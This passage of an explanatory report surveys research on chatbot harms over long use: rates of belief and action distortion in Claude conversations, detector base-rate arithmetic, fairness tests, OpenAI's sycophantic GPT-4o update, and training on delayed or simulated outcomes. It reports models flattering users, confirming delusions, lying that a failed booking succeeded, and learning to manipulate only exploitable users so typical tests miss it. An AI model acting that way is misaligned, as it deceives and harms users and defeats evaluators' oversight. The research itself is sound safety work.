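| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
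| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Reality distortion was the most common severe distortion, at 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion. They expect the rate to vary considerably between companies, since models behave differently and attract different users.

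The average hides large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. A provider whose users mostly write code could therefore report a low average rate even if its assistant gave poor advice about marriages.

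In one group of summarized conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In most of the conversations about distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as users built on each confirmation. Distortion of value judgments and actions usually stayed at a similar level, as users kept returning for another verdict or another message to send.

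The researchers found signs that the user had adopted the false belief or acted on the distortion in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and later returned to say they regretted it. The researchers call these rates a probable lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

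### Checking the ratings against a person's

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures (350 ratings). Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

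In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the filter also removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on some measure. Opus also wrongly flagged some conversations. The researchers had asked it to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but many of the conversations it flagged showed the reverse, with users demanding that Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

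### Did the problem grow?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time using conversations that users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They rated more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, including sharply around June 2025.

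The increase began around the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released. However, it built up over several months instead of jumping when the models came out, so the releases alone can't explain it. People also began to discuss riskier subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to give feedback.

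Better models could have caused part of the apparent rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 800 and the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.25%, although the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. To find out whether the problem grew, researchers would need random samples of ordinary conversations from several months, rated in the same way.

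### The problem with rare events

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

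These are people who showed signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are unwell.

Even counting the signs is difficult. Suppose that 1,500 people in a group of 1 million are heavily attached, which is OpenAI's 0.15%. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These accuracy figures are illustrative, since OpenAI's announcement did not give its own.)

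| | Heavily attached | Not heavily attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 11,300 people, of whom only about 12% are real cases. A provider that reported the share of users flagged as the true rate would give a figure of 1.13%, which is more than seven times too high. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

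A provider that knows how often its detector is wrong can correct the estimate. If $q$ is the share of people flagged, $s$ the share of real cases that the detector finds, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With the figures above, this gives a true rate of 0.15%, but the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate $f$. The provider would calculate about 0.04% if it believed $f$ was 1.1%, and about 0.26% if it believed $f$ was 0.9%. Measuring $f$ that precisely takes many careful human labels on ordinary conversations.

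If a second detector with the same accuracy checked the 11,335 flagged people and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 1,215 real cases and about 100 false ones, so more than 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, two language models may well make the same mistakes, such as taking a novelist's dialogue for a confession. The accuracy a provider needs also depends on what it does with a flag. Suggesting a break to 10,000 people who don't need one is a small nuisance, but alerting their families would be a serious intrusion.

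The same arithmetic applies to the Claude results. If Opus had wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The 50 labelled conversations can't rule this out, because they are too few and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on the rate, but a large sample doesn't reduce the proportion of conversations that are misclassified.

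Providers can also estimate violation rates before they release a model. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Like HealthBench, the method tests only the last response in a conversation.

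### Harms that only a comparison reveals

A detector that reads one conversation at a time, however accurate, would miss the harm of treating groups of people differently. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT for this kind of harm. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The OpenAI researchers took real opening messages and generated answers to each under different user names, such as names typical of women and names typical of men. Their main dataset had 1.1 million messages covering 66 common tasks.

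GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name went with which answer, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. In one message, a user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would be stereotypical.

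ChatGPT's answers vary even for the same name, so some pairs of answers will match a stereotype by chance. If both names get teaching projects half the time, a random pair will match the stereotype 25% of the time and reverse it another 25%. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of matching pairs, which gives zero in this case.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of chats. The rate was higher for storytelling, exceeding 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups.

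The researchers also looked for differences that were not necessarily harmful. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to the same question and judged that the answer for a female name used simpler language than the answer for a male name in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. A woman who gets a simply worded answer cannot know that a man might have received a more technical one, and a rater reading her conversation would find nothing wrong. A researcher with 100 pairs could not detect the difference either, because chance could easily move the result by five percentage points or more. With 100,000 pairs, chance typically moves it by less than 0.2 points.

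The small difference in language may not matter to anyone, and people might not even notice it. GPT-4o's judgments of which answer was simpler correlated only 0.48 with people's, so the researchers present these finer comparisons as a proof of concept. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, so that result is much stronger. For racial stereotypes, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.75, depending on the groups compared.

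Training that rewards single responses can reduce a harm that shows up only in aggregate. Researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, on 19 selected sets of tasks and chats. Gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. In the Sparrow experiments, by contrast, one measure of stereotyping rose slightly after training.

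The method changes only the name, so it can't detect whether a chatbot treats people differently because of how they write or what they ask about. The researchers used only English messages, two genders and four racial groups. They replayed only the first message, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

Later researchers have varied more than the user's name. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models stored user profiles that differed in gender, age, religion and ethnicity, and compared the models' answers on a test of emotional understanding. OpenAI still tests new models for this kind of fairness, and its system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on it.

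### Following people over time

Sharma's team judged each conversation separately, so it couldn't tell whether the severe ones came from many people or from a few people who each had several. It also couldn't tell whether a person's tenth conversation showed more dependence than their first.

Following the same people over time can reveal changes that don't show up in separate transcripts. When Akbulut and colleagues tracked participants over five days, they rated the chatbot as more competent with each session, whether or not it had personal information about them, but they rated the appropriateness of its answers about the same throughout. A provider could do something similar over months by linking each person's conversations, as OpenAI did when it fitted trend lines for heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

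Linking each person's conversations creates a fuller and more sensitive record of them, which Clio's privacy rules are meant to avoid. One compromise would be to keep only a few numbers for each person, such as how many of this month's conversations showed signs of dependence, and delete the text on the usual schedule. The company would still have a list of its most dependent users, which it could use to sell them things.

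Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying people as well as messages so that safeguards could respond to these patterns.

### Who checks the provider?

In all of this research, the company that makes the chatbot also chose the definitions, ran the detector and published the results. Sharma's study used one Claude model to judge conversations with other Claude models, and Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers from ChatGPT's models. A model might miss faults that it shares. Eloundou and colleagues tested this by having models from Meta and Anthropic do the same job, and these did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. Anthropic and OpenAI also published unflattering findings, including that users tended to rate potentially distorting conversations favourably.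 This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what the companies chose not to measure.

Outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private, but Sharma's team published its instructions to the classifier, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own users. For now, figures from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI found signs of attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages, so the rate depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 1,200 is a share of conversations and counts only severe cases.

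An outside auditor could solve part of this problem by running an agreed classifier on each company's data, without moving the conversations off the company's computers. The auditor would also need people to label a random sample, since the classifier could still be wrong.

### From a rate to a rule

Before a rate of harm can be used as a rule, people have to agree on which cases to count and then on how much is too much. In the Claude study, the rate of reality distortion is 0.076% if only severe cases count, about 0.5% if moderate cases count too, and about 2.2% if mild cases are also included. A company with these rates would meet a 1% limit only if mild cases were left out.

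The limit would also need an allowance for chance. If the true rate is 0.076%, a sample of 10,000 conversations should contain about eight severe cases, but it could plausibly contain three or 13. A company that checked a sample that small every month would seem to improve and get worse at random.

A single limit could also encourage a company to lower its rate by refusing to discuss relationships, or by attracting more programmers, without giving better advice to anyone. Separate limits for each subject would prevent a change in the mix of users from hiding a problem, but a company could still meet those limits by turning away the people most likely to need help. A useful rule would therefore also track how often the assistant refuses to help those people.

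## Do ratings reward these harms, and what could replace them?

The ratings that developers use to train assistants may contribute to these harms. People often prefer a response that agrees with them, even when it leaves them worse off, and training strengthens whatever raters prefer. Developers could instead ask people to rate responses later or to rate whole conversations, or they could train a preference model to value the user's independence. In one experiment with shopping advice, training on ratings that took the outcome into account produced a much more honest chatbot. Emotional dependence is harder to address this way, because a person who depends on an assistant may be quite satisfied with it.

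### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which it withdrew days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each response and carry different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

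A small change in the weights can cause this. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.85 overall and the flattering one 0.83. At 40%, the scores are 0.80 and 0.84, so training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

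The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on many fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests it required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

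An A/B test compares aggregate results from groups of users, but this one mostly counted approval, which flattery tends to produce. Including more users doesn't help if the measure rewards the harm.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI saw a problem with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the test results looked good.

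### What people approve of

Claude's users seem to have similar preferences. Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. For each kind of distortion, thumbs-ups made up a larger share of ratings in potentially distorting conversations than in all rated conversations, and this held across subjects.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings differed by type of harm. People who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, while people who had acted on Claude's words against their own values gave far fewer. Someone who sent a cruel message and lost a friend knows that they have been misled, unlike someone who now believes that their relatives are plotting against them. But the researchers often identified people who had acted against their values by their expressions of regret,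 so their low ratings are hardly surprising.

These ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show which response people liked or how they would have rated a more careful one. Experiments can compare such responses directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the *Science* study of personal disputes that Stanford described. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

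The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the instructions for the two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where 75% of people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Yet people rated the agreeable responses 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would use that chatbot again.

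The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as support. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which was instructed to condemn everybody, even people who had done nothing wrong. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do just after one conversation, not whether they made up with their friends. But the result about ratings needs fewer assumptions. An assistant that gave both kinds of answer and learned from these people's scores would learn to take their side.

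Changing the assistant's tone wouldn't solve this. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement affected people's judgments equally whether the response was warm or machine-like, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. But the agreeable responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so an independent rater told to check for that could catch some of them by reading each response on its own.

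### What a preference model rewards

Developers usually train an assistant with a preference model as well as, or instead of, raw user ratings, and the preference model may have learned better standards. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as asking the assistant to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision. A smaller model, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to harmful answers.

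Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each of the 360, and Opus marked those that encouraged the user to hand over their judgment. A standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, selected the response it scored highest from groups of up to 32. The larger the group, the more the selection reflects the preference model's scoring.

The share of harmful responses among the preference model's favourites changed little as the groups of responses grew. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are harmful. If harm doesn't affect the preference model's choices, its favourite will be harmful half the time, whether it chooses from two responses or 32. If the model always chose a harmless response when there was one, its favourite would be harmful only when every response in the group was harmful, which would happen a quarter of the time with two independent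 responses and almost never with 32.

The standard preference model did better than the thumbs-up data, which favoured these harms, but it did little to discourage them. The test used artificial prompts and a grader that the researchers describe as noisy. Full training also optimises much harder than choosing one of 32 responses, so a slight preference that the test missed could still matter.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a method that prevents post-training from increasing a model's agreement with users' stances. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on raters' preferences.) Among the models that meet this condition, the method selects the one whose responses differ least from those ordinary training would have produced. The model would keep any agreeableness it had before post-training, and the developer would still need a reliable way to measure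 agreement.

### Rating advice after the outcome

The simplest alternative is to contact users later, for example two weeks after a conversation, ask whether they are still glad of the advice, and train the preference model on their answers. By then, people who acted on bad advice would have had time to find out that it was bad. But many wouldn't reply, some would have forgotten the conversation, and the developer might have replaced the model before it had enough answers. The developer would also have to keep records linking each person to their conversations.

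Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. Their method has four steps:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. Another model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the user's needs.
4. A rater scores the conversation after seeing the outcome, and the assistant trains on that score.

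Let $U(s)$ be the value of a decision to the user if the facts are $s$. A rating straight after the conversation depends on $b$, the user's beliefs at that point, while a later rating depends on $P$, the simulator's estimate of the facts:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the possible facts. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has a certain feature and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant falsely claims that it does, and the customer is 90% convinced. The purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it is really worth −1. If an honest assistant admits that no television in the shop has the feature, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. The lie therefore gets a higher immediate rating than honesty but a lower later one. The assistant can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by changing the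 customer's beliefs, but the simulator estimates the facts without reading the conversation, so a false claim can't change $P$.

Liang and colleagues trained small open-weight models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When the training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value to customers fell below zero. One assistant told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

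The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. Each person rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirements, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the item, which counted as regret. The researchers scored true value as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable one.

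| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Participants chose from prepared questions and answers in an invented shop, but the difference is large.

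Shopping also suits the method well because a list of product features is enough to judge whether the advice was good. No such list can show whether a lonely person will have more friends in six months. A simulator's prediction would be a guess, and training would then teach the assistant the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need simulations that change as events unfold. Some benefits carried over to other tasks, including better scores on a truthfulness test, but the sycophancy score fell only slightly, from 0.685 before any of this training to 0.667 (lower is better).

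### One label for a hundred turns

Rating a whole conversation could capture drift or growing reliance that isn't visible in any single response. The developer would score each conversation with a rubric like the one for the woman's 40 turns, then make the responses in high-scoring conversations more likely. But if a 100-turn conversation gets a low score, the developer can't tell from the score which turn was to blame. Training on it directly would discourage all 100 responses, including the good ones.

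Scores for whole conversations could distinguish good habits from bad ones, but only with a lot of data. Suppose using a bad habit once lowers a conversation's score by 0.1. If each of the 100 turns also adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, the whole score varies by about 1. To detect the habit with reasonable confidence, a developer would need to compare about 800 conversations that contain it with 800 that don't. With accurate scores for each turn, eight of each would be enough.

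The developer could also replay the conversation from turn 18. The assistant would give a different response, a simulated user would continue from there, and the change in the final score would show how much that turn mattered. Doing this ten times for each of 100 turns would require generating about 50,000 new turns for one conversation. The accuracy of the result would also depend on how closely the simulated user matched a real one.

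Scoring each turn separately avoids this problem but again misses harms that are invisible in a single response. A good compromise might be to score most turns individually and use the whole-conversation score only for criteria that need it, such as whether the assistant raised the subject of reliance at least once. The whole-conversation score would then cover much less.

### Rewarding independence

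Sharma and colleagues recommend preference models that explicitly value a user's ability to judge and act for themselves. To train such a model, a developer would collect pairs of responses to the same request, have raters mark which response left more of the decision to the user, and add that judgment to the usual criteria.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to programming. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part of a program, so the programmer makes the important choices. To build the training examples, the researchers take code that people have already written and use a language model to estimate how likely each next piece is. If the pieces have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the assistant should complete the longest stretch of $n$ pieces for which

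$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the first three multiply to 0.77 and the fourth brings the product down to 0.23. The assistant therefore stops after three. It doesn't need to guess what the programmer is trying to achieve.

Personal advice is a harder case. When someone writes a message ending a relationship, the most predictable sentence may be the one they most need to think about. An assistant could also learn to sound respectful of people's independence without giving them any. In Sharma's preference-model test, the grader sometimes rated responses with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on that grader would learn to add the phrase. Independence isn't always the right priority, and the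 researchers think immediate safety should come first for someone in acute danger.

### Approval that comes from changing the person

A deeper problem with long-run ratings is that an assistant can earn approval by changing what people want instead of giving them what they already want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later exposure at +100.

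If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, with each one reflecting what he wants at that moment, the total is

$$U = r_1(\theta_1) + r_2(\theta_2) + \dots + r_H(\theta_H)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\theta_k$ is Bob's state of mind at step $k$, and $r_k(\theta_k)$ is the rating he gives the system's action in that state of mind. The total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that looks three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, while one that looks only one step ahead will leave him alone.

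A system that considers long-term effects can also prevent harm. Clickbait gets high ratings at first but later makes people distrust a service, so a system that considers only the next click will use it, while one that looks further ahead won't. But looking further ahead also gives the system time to change people until they no longer resent the harm. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time span removes the incentive for harmful influence in every case.

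They also compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when people's wishes change. All eight had flaws. Six of them were:

| What counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | Can reward changing the person, as with Bob |
| The person's wishes at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's wishes at the start | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
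| The wishes they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve those wishes |
| One set of wishes that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which wishes are correct |
| Only actions that are better than doing nothing by every set of wishes | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour in practice in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained open-weight model on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to provide it. It also learned to tell users that a travel booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

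In one version of the therapy test, the model learned to give harmful encouragement even though only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it with thumbs-ups. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else suitable advice, so a test on typical users would have found almost no harm. The models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed.

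Two remedies worked only in part. Adding safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm, although it improved scores on those tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped more. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but it learned instead to talk people out of their trips.

These experiments confirm that training on user approval can teach a model to exploit the people who give it, though the users were simulated and some of the scenarios were unrealistic. They don't confirm the prediction about long conversations. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable, and the resulting model was not significantly more harmful than one trained over one or two. The researchers expect the problem to grow as training methods improve.

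Evidence from real users since then covers only part of the theory. The GPT-4o update showed that approval ratings can shift a product used by hundreds of millions of people towards flattery. Among Claude's users, those who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-ups than average, much as the converted Bob would. But neither case shows an assistant learning to change people over months to please them later.

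### Is it paternalistic to ignore a thumbs-up?

All of these alternatives give less weight to some of people's ratings, and it is reasonable to ask what entitles a company to do that. An adult who likes a warm, agreeable assistant has made a choice, and the company may just have different tastes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone else isn't always harmful, and that an assistant that replaces people's values with its own, however kindly, may also take away their control.

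The objection is weakest against ratings that people give later. The shoppers who wanted to return their purchases changed their own minds once they had the facts, so a developer who trains on their second rating is still following their wishes. A thumbs-up is also weaker evidence of what people want than the objection requires. Someone who enjoys one flattering answer hasn't asked for years of flattery, and a company that trains on such clicks has chosen to interpret them as that request.

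The objection is much stronger when people never regret the result. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break a promise she asked for. An assistant could also soothe her worries about her health until she was happy with her diet, and she would then approve in every later rating.

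The right answer probably depends on whether the dispute is about facts or values. An assistant should correct Alice if she believes burgers protect against heart disease, even if that lowers its ratings. She should decide for herself whether to value her health more than her dinner, and on that question a developer could let her set a rule in advance and choose how hard it should be to change. OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour after the GPT-4o update. That would help people who know they want a blunter assistant, but it would also let people who most enjoy flattery ask for more of it.

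Emotional dependence is harder to classify. The woman who turns down dinner with her colleague may know what she is giving up and prefer the chatbot, or she may have come to prefer it because it was always there. A developer has little evidence to tell which is true, so it has good reason to prefer mild measures, such as having the chatbot occasionally ask her how things are going with other people, over training it to steer her away. An assistant's good intentions are not much of a safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative models reason in private before answering, that reasoning almost always justified the harm as being for the user's own good.

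## Which written rules and laws look beyond the single response?

Developers can write guidance on how an assistant should treat people over time, and lawmakers can require companies to act on long or repeated use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written such guidance, but a model can apply it only to the current conversation and any memories it can access. Laws in California and New York require a reminder after three hours of continuous use. A company can comply just by timing each session, but someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night never gets the reminder.

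### Imagining 1,000 users

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic explains that many people with different aims send Claude the same message, so Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the message and look for the best response to all of them.

One example is a message asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Of 1,000 people who send it, a few might want to hurt somebody, but most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident. The information is easy to find and gives a poisoner little extra help. Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably explain which chemicals people shouldn't combine and why. It wants Claude to be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home.

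To see why the wording matters, suppose an answer does 1 unit of good for each harmless person who receives it and 20 units of harm for each malicious one.

| | Safety question | Request for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless senders | 990 | 800 |
| Malicious senders | 10 | 200 |
| Total benefit of answering | 990 | 800 |
| Total harm of answering | 200 | 4,000 |

Most senders are harmless in both cases, so a model that guessed the intentions of one typical sender would answer both messages. Thinking about all 1,000 leads it to answer only the safety question. If $m$ is the malicious share, $b$ the benefit to each harmless person and $h$ the harm from each malicious one, answering does more good than harm when

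$$(1-m)\,b > m\,h$$

With these numbers, the malicious share must be below about 4.8%. The constitution has no such formula, but its extreme cases fit the same reasoning. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, because the harm would be so great. It can help with other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

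The exercise also affects how Claude refuses. If nearly everyone who sends a message is innocent but the information is too dangerous to give, Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge that the person asking is probably not malicious.

### Where the exercise runs out

Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, but doesn't explain how. This approach could work if Claude imagined everyone who might send the whole conversation so far, not only the latest message.

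In the case of the fraud against pensioners, suppose 10,000 people ask how quickly a same-day transfer clears, and one of them is a fraudster. He also asks for a notice telling bank customers to confirm their details and for phrases that older people find reassuring. Suppose only one other person, who trains bank staff to spot fraud, makes all three requests. The fraudster is one of 10,000 people who asked about transfers but one of two who made all three requests, so Claude would have good reason to ask what the requests are for.

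If someone spreads three requests across three accounts, Claude sees one ordinary request in each conversation. Imagining many users correctly leads Claude to answer all three, but it can't reveal that the requests belong together.

Anthropic accepts that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a pandemic without breaking any of the company's absolute prohibitions, such as the one on serious help with weapons of mass casualty. These prohibitions mainly cover cases where Claude knows it is doing something prohibited or thinks it quite likely. Anthropic also tells Claude that it is not the last line of defence, because the company and the businesses that use its models can have their own safeguards.

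One piece of guidance does apply across turns. If a user asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain. If the user adds that they want to kill their sister with it, Claude should refuse, and it may stay wary for the rest of the interaction even if the user claims to have been joking. That wariness ends when the user starts a new session, unless the assistant has some memory of the exchange.

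### Dependence and sameness in the constitution

The exercise may even work against variety. In it, Claude looks for the best way to respond to everyone who might send a message, and if 1,000 people want a wedding toast, the obvious answer is to give them all the same best toast. A better policy would be to choose at random among many good toasts. Claude could do this without seeing the other conversations, but the instruction doesn't suggest it.

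Anthropic deals with opinions separately. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so Anthropic wants it to favour approaches that help people reason well and avoid "a homogenization of views". By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and generally not volunteer its opinions. This default would prevent the slant in the debate example, but it wouldn't make the toasts more varied.

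The constitution accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Asking Claude for code is fine if the person does not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

This standard is sensible but hard to apply within one session. By default Claude suggests professional help when people discuss personal struggles, but users can turn this off if they only want to vent and show no signs of risk. For one bad evening, that seems right. But if the woman who moved to a new city asked only to vent every evening for two months, Claude could follow the guidance each time, and nobody would ever mention professional help. Asking what she would endorse on reflection may not help either,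 because two months of chats may have changed what she wants, as the conspiracy theories changed Bob.

Anthropic could instead have written a fixed rule, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. It argues that if Claude learned to follow that rule even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that protects itself first. Anthropic concedes that clear rules make violations easier to identify. It is much easier for a rater to check whether a response mentions a therapist than whether it was the best policy for everyone who might have sent the message, partly because two raters could imagine different sets of senders.

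### OpenAI's guidance on ties, beliefs and memory

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses some of these harms more directly. Under guidance added in October 2025, the model should respect users' real-world ties and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI also extended its self-harm guidance to cover delusions and mania, where the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same month, describes the related aim of guiding people in distress towards real-world support.

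A rater could apply much of this guidance to a single response. A message that tells a user "I understand you better than your friends do" breaks it by itself, but a long series of kind messages that happen to fill the user's every evening probably doesn't break it.

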